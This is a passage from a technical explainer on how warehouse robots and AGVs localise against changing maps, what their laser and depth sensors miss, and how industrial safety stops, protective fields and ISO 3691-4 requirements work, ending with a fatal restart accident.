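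The distance filter can handle long-lasting changes because it doesn't check whether anything moves, so Zimmerman and colleagues are too sweeping when they likewise write that standard filters fail on such changes. Fox and colleagues ran the distance filter in a university department with a map that showed only the walls, and it ignored the desks and chairs. In the pallet example, it would discard the 35 short readings and keep the 25 good ones if the estimate was right to begin with.

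The filter makes no difference, though, if the estimate is already a metre off. The pallet readings then match the wall on the map, and the 25 real wall readings look too long, which the filter doesn't check for. It also misses small offsets. With a σ of 10 cm, it discards only readings more than about 23 cm short, so the 20 cm stack still shifts the estimate by 12 cm. If somebody removes a mapped rack, the readings there become longer, and the filter keeps them all.

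Large objects are a problem even when the robot's builders know about them. Renz, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing semi-static objects in AMR applications*, studied a delivery robot that boards a shuttle bus. The bus never parks in exactly the same spot, and it can fill 120 degrees of the robot's view. Their best solution was to put printed markers on the bus, although stored maps were supposed to replace that kind of fixed reference.

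Small changes also accumulate over weeks. For *When and Where Localization Fails* (2025), Dannaoui, Laconte and colleagues scanned a forest trail and a campus every week from February to April 2025 and tested how well simulated scans could be aligned with the resulting maps. The better of two alignment methods generally kept errors within 20 cm and 1 degree. The campus changed less than the forest, but parked vehicles still caused significant deviations there.

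Zimmerman and colleagues added a source of information that doors and furniture don't affect. Their robot had four cameras and software that read the room numbers along an office corridor. Beforehand, they recorded where the robot could read each number. When the robot later read a number, the software deleted the half of its particles with the lowest weights and placed new ones in the area where that number was visible.

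One test used a corridor where every door was closed, although the map showed them all open. The robot began each of ten runs with no initial estimate of its position and only 300 particles. AMCL came within half a metre of the true position in two runs, and in one of those its average error afterwards was over 10 metres. The text-based method succeeded in all ten, with average errors of 18 to 37 cm.

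The closed doors explain only part of this difference. In another ten runs the doors were open, as on the map, and AMCL still converged in only three. The corridor was highly symmetrical, and 300 particles are few for searching a whole floor. The experiment is good evidence that signs help a robot find its position from scratch, but it provides little evidence about how a robot that already knows its position responds to an unexpected row of pallets.

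### What happened in long deployments

Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, report on robots that patrolled an office and helped in a care home, covering 116 km in a total of 104 days. The robots used adaptive Monte Carlo localisation on a fixed map. Hawes and colleagues explain that localisation did not get worse, even though the buildings changed, because walls dominated the robots' surroundings. The robots also returned regularly to a charging dock, where the software reset their position to the dock's known location.

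Their failure counts from 2015 concern navigation. They list every attempt to recover from three kinds of trouble:

| Trouble | Successful recoveries | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No valid path | 707 | 993 |
| Bumper pressed | 177 | 148 |
| Stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

That is 2,288 attempts in about 68 km, or one every 30 metres, though a single incident could account for many. The successful recoveries in the office clustered near doors and desks. None of the seven continuous runs that year ended because of a localisation error. One ended when a decorator switched the robot off, and the others because of software bugs or faulty equipment. The longest lasted 28 days. Hawes and colleagues don't count localisation errors separately, so the robots may have had some that they recovered from or that the next visit to the dock corrected.

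*The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) covers 3,199 deployments of four CoBot robots, which travelled 1,006 km between 2011 and 2014. An operator had to correct the robot's position in 196 deployments, about 6%. More than 80% of the corrections came within the first 500 metres, largely because the operator had entered an inaccurate starting position, so unmapped objects were not the main cause.

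In the earlier CoBot data, which covered 131 km, Biswas and Veloso found that errors clustered in a few places. The worst area on the most heavily used floor had 10 errors in 263 visits, while many other places that differed from the map caused no trouble. After an error, the robot nearly always stopped safely and emailed the research group. The exception occurred when a broken laser scanner returned its maximum range in every direction and the robot hit the corner of a wall.

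The CoBots' map came from the building's blueprints and left out furniture on purpose. Until early 2014, the software tried to ignore anything that wasn't on the map. Its replacement, episodic non-Markov localisation, uses unmapped objects to work out how far the robot has moved, but not where it is in the building. If the robot detects an unmapped table from two successive positions, the software no longer has to treat each scan of the table as independent.

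The average distance between corrections rose from 4.79 km to 8.13 km after the switch to the new method. On the most cluttered floor, where most of what the robots detected wasn't on the map, it rose sevenfold, from 0.62 km to 4.42 km. The two methods ran in different years, so other improvements may have contributed, but an increase that large is hard to explain without the new method.

These results are encouraging for buildings with plenty of visible walls. Warehouses are harder because racks and stacked goods often hide the walls. SDU's *Reliable AMR localization in dynamic industrial environments*, an undated plan for a PhD project with robots from the manufacturer MiR, describes rapidly changing sites, such as large warehouses and distribution centres, as "currently problematic to operate in".

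### Updating the map

A robot could update an out-of-date map as it drives, but Biswas and Veloso point out that in cafés and study areas, a map of today's chairs would be wrong again tomorrow. Updating is more useful for a rack that has moved for good, or for pallets that will stay for a week.

Engineers have devised many rules for updating an occupancy grid. *A Survey of Map Construction and Management Methods for Single Embodied Agents* describes one in which old observations gradually lose weight, so new ones can erase the record of an object that has gone. Another gives each cell a probability of switching between occupied and free. A third detects regular cycles, which would suit a loading bay that fills up every morning.

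Jubro Kool and Lillskog's software uses the stored map until it stops matching the laser readings, then builds a temporary map of the changed area and merges it into the main one. An AGV using this method could work out its position after the researchers added or removed objects, but the test area was only about 20 square metres.

Software can also select features by their geometry and by how long they last. *Curating Long-term Vector Maps* (2020) describes software that turns repeated scans into a map of line segments and tries to keep only the permanent ones. In three sets of recordings, it identified all 7 doorways, even though some of the doors had been open only once, and ignored all 73 short-term features. Distances between features were accurate to about 2 cm on average, and the maps didn't get worse as the software added more runs.

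Updating can damage a good map. If a robot's estimate of its position is slightly off, it records new objects in slightly wrong places. On its next trip it uses those objects to find its position, so it starts with the old error and adds a new one. If each update adds a 2 cm error, after 100 updates the map will typically be about 20 cm off when the errors point in random directions, and 2 metres off when they all point the same way.

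Stefanini, Ciancolini and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Map Updating for Long-Term Operations in Dynamic Environments*, try to prevent this by counting the laser beams that disagree with the map. If only a few disagree, the software treats the differences as real changes and updates the map. If more disagree, it stops updating. If the number passes a second, higher threshold, it treats the robot as lost and estimates its position again.

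This test can't distinguish a changed building from a lost robot, since both make many beams disagree with the map. In the pallet example, 35 of the 60 beams disagree even though the robot's position estimate is exactly right. Depending on the thresholds, the software might refuse to add the pallets, or it might start looking for a new position, and a wrong position fits the readings well. A strict threshold keeps errors out of the map, but it also keeps out the largest real changes.

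*Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways of updating a map over three months. The robot navigated by camera in a small forest park in Czechia. An operator first drove it round a short loop, and it stored images and their distinctive visual features at 32 places along the way. On later trips it matched those features with its current view and steered to correct any sideways shift. It drove the loop 178 times, by day and night and in sun and light rain, and recorded 5,696 images.

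The researchers then replayed the images with each updating method and compared the calculated shifts with shifts people had marked by hand. They had also tried three of the methods on the moving robot. With the original map, it navigated steadily until the light changed a lot, such as from day to night, and then failed. When it replaced the whole map with the latest images, the robot adapted to the light, but small errors accumulated over many trips, and the method did worse than the researchers had expected. They cite earlier field work that compared this buildup of errors to making a "photocopy of a photocopy".

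The two best methods changed the map slowly. Each kept 500 features for each place and replaced 25 of them on every trip. The second-best method scored features by how often they had matched correctly or incorrectly. The best method also checked those scores for daily and longer cycles, so it could use different features at noon and at midnight. Both worked best when they penalised features only for wrong matches and not for failing to appear, which makes sense for features that are visible only in daylight.

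The exact 5% figure may not apply to a lidar in a warehouse, where a forklift can change half an aisle in an hour. A map that changes this slowly would still be out of date when the next robot arrived. The SDU plan is meant to avoid the compromise by keeping two layers. The first shows the building, and the robots cannot alter it. The second shows temporary objects. All the robots share this layer and update it continually, and they can use it when no walls are visible. Errors in the temporary layer would never reach the permanent one, but the software has to tell a pallet from a wall to put each in the right layer.

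## What do the sensors miss, and what do they say about what they detect?

The pallets and crowds that mislead localisation do reflect laser light back to the robot. Some objects don't, either because no beam reaches them or because the light that hits them goes elsewhere. When a sensor does detect an object, the navigation software usually receives little more than its position.

### One slice, 20 cm above the floor

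A typical safety scanner sweeps a laser beam round in a single horizontal plane. Suppose a robot carries one exactly 0.2 metres above a level floor and meets four hazards:

| Hazard | Height | Reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift tine | raised to 0.5 m | No. The beam passes 30 cm below it and may hit the forklift's body, a metre or so behind the tip. |
| Table edge | 0.75 m | No, although the legs return readings. |
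| Corner of an empty pallet | up to 0.14 m | No. The beam passes 6 cm above it. |
| Hole in the floor | below 0 m | No. The scan is the same as it would be over an intact floor. |

The space between the table legs therefore counts as free floor. A low robot can drive through it, but one with a tall load will hit the tabletop. The scanner may also miss the legs. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists minimum detectable object settings from 20 to 150 mm in diameter, and a 40 mm leg is too thin for a scanner set to 70 mm. According to *Omobot* (2024), which describes a low-cost robot that searches rooms for people who have fallen, a lidar may detect an office chair's stem while the robot runs into the wider feet below it.

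A slight tilt changes these results. If the scanner points one degree downwards, its beam is only 13 cm above the floor at a distance of 4 metres, so it hits the pallet. But the beam is higher closer to the robot, so it passes over the pallet once the robot is within about 3.4 metres. If the software updates its grid in the usual way, it then treats the beams passing overhead as evidence that the pallet's cell is free.

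A lower scanner would detect the pallet but not the other three hazards. More scanners help but leave gaps. In *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*, Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) calculated that four flat scanners on one AGV would still leave large regions in front of it uncovered. When they added a vertical scanner in tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the AGV stopped for an overhanging ladder, a moving mock tine and a raised plate. But the plate had to be in line with the scanner, and they point out that a plate in a factory might not be.

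A sensor has to point at the floor to detect a hole. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) describes systems that tilt a flat lidar and infer a hole wherever no light comes back. The sensor maker SICK sells a 3D safety camera that can stop an AGV when the floor ahead no longer matches a stored contour. According to SICK's *Operating Instructions safeVisionary2* (2024), the camera can detect a 40 cm square opening from 2 metres away, or a 1 metre square opening from 4 metres.

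### Where the light goes

Time-of-flight cameras, like lidars, measure distance by timing reflected light. Clear glass lets most of the light through, so the sensor measures the distance to whatever is behind it. According to SICK's manual, the camera does not detect transparent objects.

A mirror deflects the sensor's light. If a mirror 2 metres away turns a beam towards a rack 3 metres to the side, the light travels 5 metres before the rack scatters it back. The sensor therefore records an object 5 metres straight ahead, and the software marks the cells behind the mirror as free.

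A shiny surface that faces the sensor can return too much light. When NIST's AGV drove towards a shiny flat plate, its safety scanner produced false readings much closer than the plate, and the AGV repeatedly stopped and started, which is a nuisance but safer than driving on. According to the industry explanation given by Bostelman and colleagues, bright reflections blind the scanner, and safety standards require it to shut down when that happens.

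Dark surfaces absorb most of the light. For a matt surface wider than the beam, the returned light is roughly proportional to ρ/d², where ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects and d is its distance. White card might reflect 90%, while Keyence gives 1.8% as the minimum reflectance for its scanner. The darker surface returns a fiftieth of the light, so it has to be about seven times closer (√50) to produce an equally strong signal. Distance measurements to dark surfaces are also less precise. SICK's *Technical Information safeVisionary2* (2023) lists a typical random error of 2 mm for a surface 2 metres away that reflects all the light, and 12 mm for one that reflects 4%.

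Airborne dust scatters some of the light back early, so a dense cloud can register as an object. Dust on the sensor's window weakens every reading. SICK recommends mounting the camera high and pointing it at the floor, away from moving air. The camera can send a warning when its window is dirty.

A spill is too flat for any of these sensors to measure reliably. It lies far below the scan plane, and a puddle may be 2 mm deep, while even a camera pointed at the floor has a systematic error of up to 20 mm at short range, according to SICK. The robots that slipped on butter had the same problem. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) proposes a radio system that doesn't depend on the robot's own sensors. It tracks each AGV, typically to within 30 cm, and signals it to stop before it enters a virtual fence around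 a hazard such as a spill, though someone still has to find the spill and draw the fence.

Depth cameras that use other methods have similar trouble. Stereo cameras match points between two images, so they can fail on blank walls and repeated patterns. Structured-light cameras project a pattern and measure how it deforms, so they can fail in bright light or on gloss and glass. *Why robots still struggle to see the real world* (Chen, 2026) lists black rubber, glossy packaging, transparent film and sunlit doorways among the cases that laboratory tests miss. Chen is vice president of engineering at Orbbec, which sells structured-light, stereo and time-of-flight cameras as well as lidar, so he has less reason than staff at most vendors to play down the faults of any one type.

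### Cylinders that stand for a person

Safety tests need a consistent stand-in for a person. The American standard B56.5 uses two cylinders. One, 600 mm long and 200 mm in diameter, lies on the floor at any angle. The other, 400 mm tall and 70 mm in diameter, stands upright and is about as thick as a slim lower leg. ASTM's *Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017), a standard test method, describes the cylinders as "representing humans".

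The scanner in the example above would have trouble detecting the first cylinder. When the cylinder lies on the floor, its top is exactly 0.2 metres high, so the scan plane would barely touch it. NIST mounted its scanner at 0.1 metres, where the plane passes through the middle of the cylinder.

The standard originally assumed that vehicles detected obstacles by touch, so it didn't specify what the cylinders' surfaces should be like. A bumper works equally well on black cloth and white paint, but an optical sensor doesn't. Bostelman and Shackleford, in *Performance Measurements Towards Improved Manufacturing Vehicle Safety*, a 2009 paper, report what happened when NIST tested a flash lidar, a camera that lights the whole scene at once and measures a distance at every pixel:

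- Two cylinders lying side by side were hard to detect at 2 metres and undetectable beyond that. The one with matt black paint was much harder to detect than the metal one.
- The sensor never detected a pane of glass, only its frame.
- It performed poorly on a flat plate that faced it from a metre away, but detected the plate when it was tilted 45 degrees.
- It had no trouble with cinder blocks, painted or bare.

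In 2010 NIST proposed a new test piece and surface coatings, and the standards committee accepted them.

The same 2009 paper gives detection rates for forklift tines. The researchers pushed the sensor towards a pair of tines on a cart, usually at only 9 cm per second, and judged from the recordings how much of the time it detected them:

| View and listed height | Whole approach | Last 1 m | Last 0.5 m |
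|---|---|---|---|
| First side, 4 cm | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second side, 4 cm | 17% | 57% | 100% |
| Front, 4 cm | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First side, 8 cm | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second side, 8 cm | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Front, 8 cm | 27% | 85% | 100% |

Bostelman and Shackleford attribute the two rows of zeros to the software, which discarded everything below 4 cm to avoid detecting the floor as an obstacle. Their text gives the tine heights as 25 and 50 cm, which contradicts the table, so the heights are doubtful. The effect of distance is clearer. Most detections came late, and a detection in the last metre may be too late to prevent a collision. In the 2012 tests, NIST's AGV needed about 1.7 metres to coast to a stop from 1 metre per second.

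Bostelman and Shackleford concluded that this sensor was not good enough for safety use. Their percentages apply to one early model and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. The result for glass is less dated, since SICK's 2024 manual lists the same limitation.

### Laser plane, depth camera and 3D lidar

No single sensor in this comparison has the best coverage, range and safety rating:

| | Safety laser scanner | 3D safety camera | 3D lidar |
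|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Keyence SZ-V | SICK safeVisionary2 | Ouster |
| Coverage | 190° in one plane | 68° wide, 42° high for the protective field | Up to 360° wide, 90° high |
| Range | Several metres for safety use | 2 m for a leg, up to 4 m for a body | Up to 100 m |
| Safety rating | Usual choice where level d is required | Level c | "Functional safety features" announced in 2026 |

Performance levels run from a to e and indicate how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. In *Design, evaluation and possible alternatives for AGV safety systems*, a 2019 thesis written at the AGV maker InSystems, Misuraca works out that a stop triggered by a laser scanner needs level d. It needs that level because an AGV can seriously injure people, who are often near it but may be able to get out of its way.

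Level c allows an average of 1 to 3 dangerous failures per million hours, and level d allows 0.1 to 1. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year could therefore average up to 1.5 dangerous failures a year at level c and up to 0.5 at level d. These figures cover only equipment faults. If a scanner misses a tine because its beam passes underneath, the scanner is still working correctly, so the miss doesn't affect its rating.

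SICK's camera covers the height that the laser plane misses, but it has a narrower view and a lower rating, which SICK still listed as level c in September 2026. On a vehicle that needs level d, the camera can supplement a laser scanner but can't replace one on its own.

Ouster's 3D lidar has far more range and coverage. A company announcement, RoboticsTomorrow's *Ouster Introduces 3D Industrial Sensor Suite for High-Volume Material Handling Applications* (2022), said the lidar detects common warehouse obstacles that flat scanners miss, and described its safety certifications as "upcoming". S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Ouster unveils Rev8 OS digital lidar sensors with native color* reports the functional safety features of the 2026 model. Such features can help a manufacturer build a safety system, but they aren't the same as a certified performance level.

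In *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, Chen (2026) advises buyers to go by the maximum range a sensor achieves on the surfaces and in the lighting they expect.

A 3D lidar also has blind spots close to the robot. *TOPGN* (2024), a paper on glass detection, notes that lidars can miss obstacles closer than 1.5 metres. *REASAN* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with a lidar above its head that avoided obstacles 34 cm high but not one of 30 cm. The robot also fell over when a small box hanging from a rod approached quickly from behind. Its control software had been trained in simulations without small overhanging objects, so the box produced input unlike its training data.

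In June 2026 the Norwegian company Sonair announced that its 3D ultrasonic sensor had been certified for level d. *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026) reports that the sensor covers 180 degrees in both directions. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Wessling that a flat scanner covers only "a single horizontal slice" and misses a person leaning in towards the robot. Sandven is selling the alternative, but NIST's work supports his point about the geometry. He also says ultrasound helps around glass and dust. The usual test pieces didn't suit the sensor because they are defined by their optical properties, while an ultrasonic sensor responds to how well an object reflects sound.

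### What an occupied cell leaves out

A flat scanner's basic reading is a distance and an angle. Suppose a beam pointing 20 degrees to the left hits a surface 3.7 metres away. The software calculates that the surface is 3.7 × cos 20° = 3.48 metres ahead and 3.7 × sin 20° = 1.27 metres to the left. In a grid of 5 cm cells, with the robot at the corner of the first cell, that is the 70th cell ahead and the 26th to the left, which the software marks as occupied.

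A 3D camera produces more data but still does not identify objects. SICK's camera measures 217,088 pixels up to 30 times a second. For each pixel, it sends a distance, the brightness of the returned light and a few status flags, such as whether the reading is valid. SICK warns that this data is not suitable for safety functions unless engineers add further measures. The camera's separate safety output simply switches off when something is in the protective field.

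*TOPGN* stores the brightness of lidar returns, which a grid normally discards, and uses it to work out where glass might be. This takes several scans per pane, and if the robot's position estimate is off, the method can put the glass in the wrong place and leave the robot stuck in a narrow passage.

A planner that has only an ordinary occupancy grid treats a person, an empty bag and a crate of glass alike. The pattern of occupied cells gives a few clues. A person's legs, for example, produce two small clusters, but so do two table legs. A spill produces no occupied cells, so wet and dry floor both appear as free space.

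One scan also can't show which objects will move, although several scans can show which are already moving. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a driverless forklift for construction sites that groups lidar points into clusters, tracks each cluster and checks whether its predicted path crosses the forklift's. The system can track objects of any kind without categories such as "person" or "vehicle". But it can only extrapolate motion it has measured, so it can't predict when a person standing still will start to walk.

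### Is it a defect to treat every object alike?

For a safety stop, treating every object alike is mostly an advantage, although it means the robot also stops for an empty bag. Suppose a robot stopped only for objects that its software labelled as people, and the software recognised people 99.9% of the time. A fleet of these robots that met people 2,000 times a day would fail to stop about twice a day. A robot that stops for every object it detects cannot make that mistake. Michael Bearman takes a similar position in his EHS Today commentary *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026).

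However, "everything" means only objects that cross the scan plane and return enough light. Sandven says integrators make up for the gaps with large safety margins and low speeds. These measures help when part of the hazard crosses the plane, such as the legs of a person leaning forward, but not with a forklift's tine if the rest of the forklift is outside the protective field.

A robot can stop for a tine without recognising it, as NIST's AGV did for the mock tine because the plane of its vertical scanner covered the right height. A spill is harder to detect because it looks like flat floor to the sensor, even with better coverage. To avoid the spill, the robot needs a sensor that can distinguish wet floor from dry, or a person to mark the area as closed.

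## How does an industrial safety stop work?

When a safety scanner detects an object, it can stop the vehicle without the navigation software. The scanner switches off an electrical output, and the loss of that signal triggers the brakes. This prevents a collision only if the scanner detects the object far enough ahead, so engineers have to base the length of the protective field on the vehicle's speed and brakes.

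Early AGVs had contact bumpers instead of laser scanners and drove slowly enough that a collision did no harm, according to *Safety laser scanners boost AGV productivity and safety* (Strutt, 2012). Strutt worked for the scanner maker SICK. A scanner detects an obstacle before the vehicle touches it, so vehicles with scanners could go faster.

### From a laser return to a halted wheel

Strutt describes three zones around a typical vehicle. An object in the outer zone may set off an alarm, one in the middle zone slows the vehicle, and one in the inner zone stops it. The outer two zones are warning fields, and the inner one is the protective field.

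Suppose an AMR is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a pallet left in an aisle. The warning field that slows it down reaches 4 metres ahead, and its protective field reaches 1.7 metres.

1. Laser light returns from the pallet, and the scanner calculates that the pallet is inside the warning field. By default, a scanner has to detect an object on two revolutions before it responds, according to Kidman (2018), in *How AGV protective fields influence productivity*.
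2. The vehicle slows to 0.75 metres per second.
3. Encoders on the wheels measure the lower speed, and the scanner switches to a protective field only 0.67 metres long.
4. If the planner hasn't found a way round, the vehicle keeps approaching until the pallet is inside the protective field.
5. The scanner switches off its safety output, which engineers call an output signal switching device.
6. The safety controller registers the missing signal, stops the motors and applies the brakes.
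7. The vehicle stands still until the field is clear and any other condition for a restart holds.

If the vehicle takes 0.25 seconds to respond and then slows gently, by 0.5 metres per second every second, it covers about 2.1 metres before it reaches the lower speed. The pallet is then 1.9 metres away, still outside the longer protective field. The planner has another 1.7 seconds to steer away before the shorter field reaches the pallet.

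The international standard *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023) uses the term "protective stop" for a stop that a protective device triggers. A person triggers an emergency stop with a manual control.

### Why navigation has no say in it

Navigation software is large, changes often and can be wrong about the vehicle's position, so it is hard to prove that it will stop the vehicle every time. The safety chain only has to detect whether anything is in the field, and it has few enough parts that engineers can analyse what happens when each one fails.

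The safety stop and the navigation system can share a scanner. *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the safety equipment maker Pilz, describes an AGV whose safety scanner also supplies data for mapping and for steering around obstacles. The steering uses ROS, an open-source software package, and Pilz labels it "non safety rated". If a person blocks the aisle, the vehicle depends on the safety stop.

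The scanner keeps its output signal on as long as the protective field is clear. If a pallet enters the field, the signal switches off and the vehicle stops. A broken cable, a failed scanner or a loss of power also removes the signal and stops the vehicle. If the scanner sent a signal only when it detected something, a broken cable might go unnoticed until the vehicle hit somebody. Many vehicles also have brakes that springs press shut and electricity holds open, so a power failure stops the wheels too. The drawback is that some faults stop a vehicle when nothing is in its way.

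The stop itself can be abrupt or controlled. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | The brakes alone stop it |
| 1 | On until the vehicle has stopped, then off | The motors slow it down, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors slow it down and hold it in place |

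A category 0 stop works even if the motor controller has failed, but it can jolt the load. Pilz lists load stability during a "hard" safety stop among the risks a site has to assess. A category 1 stop is gentler, but the safety system has to check that the vehicle is slowing down. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop allows a quick restart, but the motors could still move the vehicle, so the safety system has to keep checking that it stays still.

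### How long the field has to be

The protective field has to cover the distance the vehicle travels before it stops, plus a margin:

S = v · t + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the speed, t is the time between an object entering the field and the start of braking, a is the deceleration, and m is a margin for measurement errors. With a response time of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the field lengths are:

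| Speed | Response | Braking | Margin | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.375 m | 1.125 m | 0.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.300 m | 0.720 m | 0.2 m | 1.22 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.188 m | 0.281 m | 0.2 m | 0.67 m |

Halving the speed shortens the field by about 60%, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

The response time includes the scanner, the controller and the brakes. In places with dust, welding sparks or heavy vibration, engineers can set the scanner to wait for more than two detections, which prevents some false stops. Kidman notes that every additional scan lengthens the response time. If a revolution takes 0.03 seconds, each extra scan adds 4.5 cm to the field at 1.5 metres per second. Kidman also worked for SICK, which sells the kind of more reliable scanner he recommends to avoid this delay.

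The deceleration depends on the floor as well as the brakes. If a wet patch halved it to 0.5 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s that detected a person at the edge of its 1.7-metre field would need more than 2.6 metres to stop, even without the margin. It would reach the person at about 0.96 m/s, even though the scanner had worked correctly. Pilz mentions that the floor affects braking and that the stopping distance needs to be tested at the site.

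A correctly sized field also cannot protect someone who steps out too close to the vehicle. If a person comes round a corner 1.2 metres ahead, the same vehicle on a dry floor hits them at almost 0.8 metres per second. Pilz therefore lists corners as danger spots that the site has to assess separately.

### How speed sets the gap a robot can pass through

A longer protective field makes it harder to steer round an obstacle, because the field turns with the robot. Suppose the field is 1 metre wide and the robot turns 30 degrees to pass a box. The outer front corner of the field then reaches this far to the side, measured from the middle of the robot's front:

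S · sin 30° + 0.5 · cos 30°

At 1.5 metres per second, the safety field reaches about 1.28 metres to one side, and at half that speed it reaches 0.77 metres. If a rack stands 1 metre away on that side, the robot can pass at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the rack is inside the field and the robot stops, even though it would have fitted. A planner that doesn't take the field into account may therefore choose paths on which the safety system stops the robot.

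An AGV's permitted speed also depends on its clearance. In Pilz's example, based on ISO 3691-4, an AGV can drive at full speed if it has at least 500 mm free on each side. It may pass between 100 and 500 mm from a wall only if the site has declared that side of the aisle an "operating hazard zone". The site must add warnings and signs in this zone, and the AGV may not exceed 1.2 metres per second. A robot 0.8 metres wide needs a gap of 1.8 metres to drive at full speed. In the hazard zone it could pass through a gap of 1.4 metres, with 500 mm on the side where the person stands and 100 mm on the wall side.

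Pilz lets the site either declare several hazard zones, with lower speeds, or have the AGV drive at full speed and stop for obstacles. The better choice depends on traffic. Over 20 metres, the lower speed adds about 3.3 seconds to every trip. If each stop adds 30 seconds, slowing down saves time only when it prevents a stop on more than one trip in nine.

### Fields of the wrong size

*Using laser scanners* (2015), from the institute of Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), examined how companies set these fields for transport vehicles that approach a fixed transfer station and for industrial trucks in the narrow aisles of high-bay warehouses. Users often ignored the extra safety distance that the scanner's manufacturer specifies, or had a poor understanding of how scanners work.

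The extra distance is necessary because a scanner measures with some error and detects objects unreliably along the edge of the field. A field drawn in the manufacturer's software can therefore have an unprotected strip just inside its boundary. The size of the error depends on the object's reflectivity and distance, the temperature, and the age of the components.

If someone leaves out the 0.2 metre margin, the field is only 1.5 metres long. If the scanner also misses objects in the outer 10 cm of the field, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second starts to respond 1.4 metres from a person and hits them at about 0.45 metres per second. This happens even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, and a quick test with a large, bright box might not reveal the mistake.

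A field can also extend too close to its surroundings. If its boundary almost touches a rack, measurement error sometimes makes the rack appear to be inside the field, and the vehicle stops for no visible reason. A narrow aisle may not have room for both the extra safety distance and a gap to the rack. The engineer then has to lower the speed, widen the aisle or keep people out.

The institute gives no counts, so the study doesn't show what share of vehicles had a wrongly sized field or whether anyone got hurt. The study is also more than ten years old. Scanners have improved since then, but the user still has to enter the field's dimensions correctly.

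### Performance levels and the detection of people

The standard ISO 13849 defines performance levels a to e, which limit only dangerous failures, such as a fault that leaves the vehicle unable to stop for a person. They do not limit faults that stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

To reach a performance level, engineers consider how the system is structured, how long its parts last, how many of its own faults it detects, and whether a single cause could disable two parts at once. Strutt gives the requirement for slowing and stopping a vehicle as "category 3, PLd". In category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, which in practice usually means two channels that check each other. These structural categories are separate from the stop categories of IEC 60204-1.

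The level applies to the whole chain, so the failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose the scanner, the controller and the brakes each average 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours. Each part alone is below level d's limit of 1, but together they average 1.2, which is only level c. A better controller cannot raise the chain to level e because, according to Kidman, the type of laser scanner that AGVs use limits any safety function to level d.

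Pilz lists the minimum levels that ISO 3691-4 required in its 2020 edition:

| Safety function | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Detecting people | d |
| Braking | d |
| Emergency stop | d |
| Detecting excessive speed | c |
| Moving only while someone holds a control, in manual mode | c |
| Load handling | b, often higher after a risk assessment |

The 2023 edition has separate clauses on detecting people in the vehicle's path and on testing that detection. ISO defines the path as the area the truck sweeps with its load and any trailers, so a wide load widens the area where the system has to detect people. The definitions cover contact bumpers and "virtual bumpers", which are contactless devices such as laser scanners. A virtual bumper may stop the truck or change its speed or path.

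These clauses are about people. The vehicle usually stops for a pallet too, but a vehicle that passes its tests for detecting people could still hit an object unlike the test pieces, particularly one outside the scan plane.

The standard applies to both AGVs and AMRs. It doesn't cover public roads, the added hazards of areas open to the public, or vehicles made before its publication in June 2023. The European standard it replaced dated from 1997, so vehicles on the same floor may meet quite different requirements. BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the 2023 edition as current.

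### Docking and picking up a load

An AGV's full-length protective field would detect a pallet and stop the vehicle before its forks could enter the pallet. Near a dock or a load, the safety system therefore switches to a smaller field or disables part of the field.

Scanners store several sets of fields, and Kidman describes sets that allow for permanent objects such as machinery, fences and docking areas. The inputs that select a set can come from the wheel encoders or from software. If the selection depends on the navigation software's position estimate, and a row of pallets throws that estimate off, the robot might shrink its field in the middle of an aisle. Engineers can guard against this by also requiring a signal that doesn't depend on the map, such as one from a sensor that detects the dock.

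With a smaller field, the site has to protect people in other ways. ISO defines five kinds of zone:

| Zone | What it is |
|---|---|
| Operating zone | The defined area where a truck operates |
| Operating hazard zone | A part of the operating zone where the truck can endanger a person, such as a load transfer area or a narrow passage |
| Restricted zone | An enclosed area that keeps unauthorised people out |
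| Confined zone | An enclosed area that keeps everybody out |
| Public zone | A space open to everyone, including people without training or instruction |

People may still be present in a hazard zone, and they rely on low speed, warnings, training and any remaining detection to stay safe. An enclosed zone depends less on how people behave, but it takes up floor space and makes the vehicles harder for staff to reach. Amazon's fenced floors, which only specialists may enter, follow the same principle as a restricted zone.

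### Restarting

A vehicle that restarts by itself needs no attention after a pedestrian has walked past. ISO defines automatic restart as resuming operation "without outside input", and adds that the truck starts only after the conditions that stopped it have cleared. However, someone may still be in danger when the vehicle's detection field is clear.

A warehouse worker in Washington State died when the raised forks of a laser-guided vehicle came down on him. He was probably bending or kneeling under the forks, outside the path of the vehicle's sensor, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. The vehicle had stopped for an object and resumed operation once the object was gone. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, writes that the worker was trying to remove a piece of debris.

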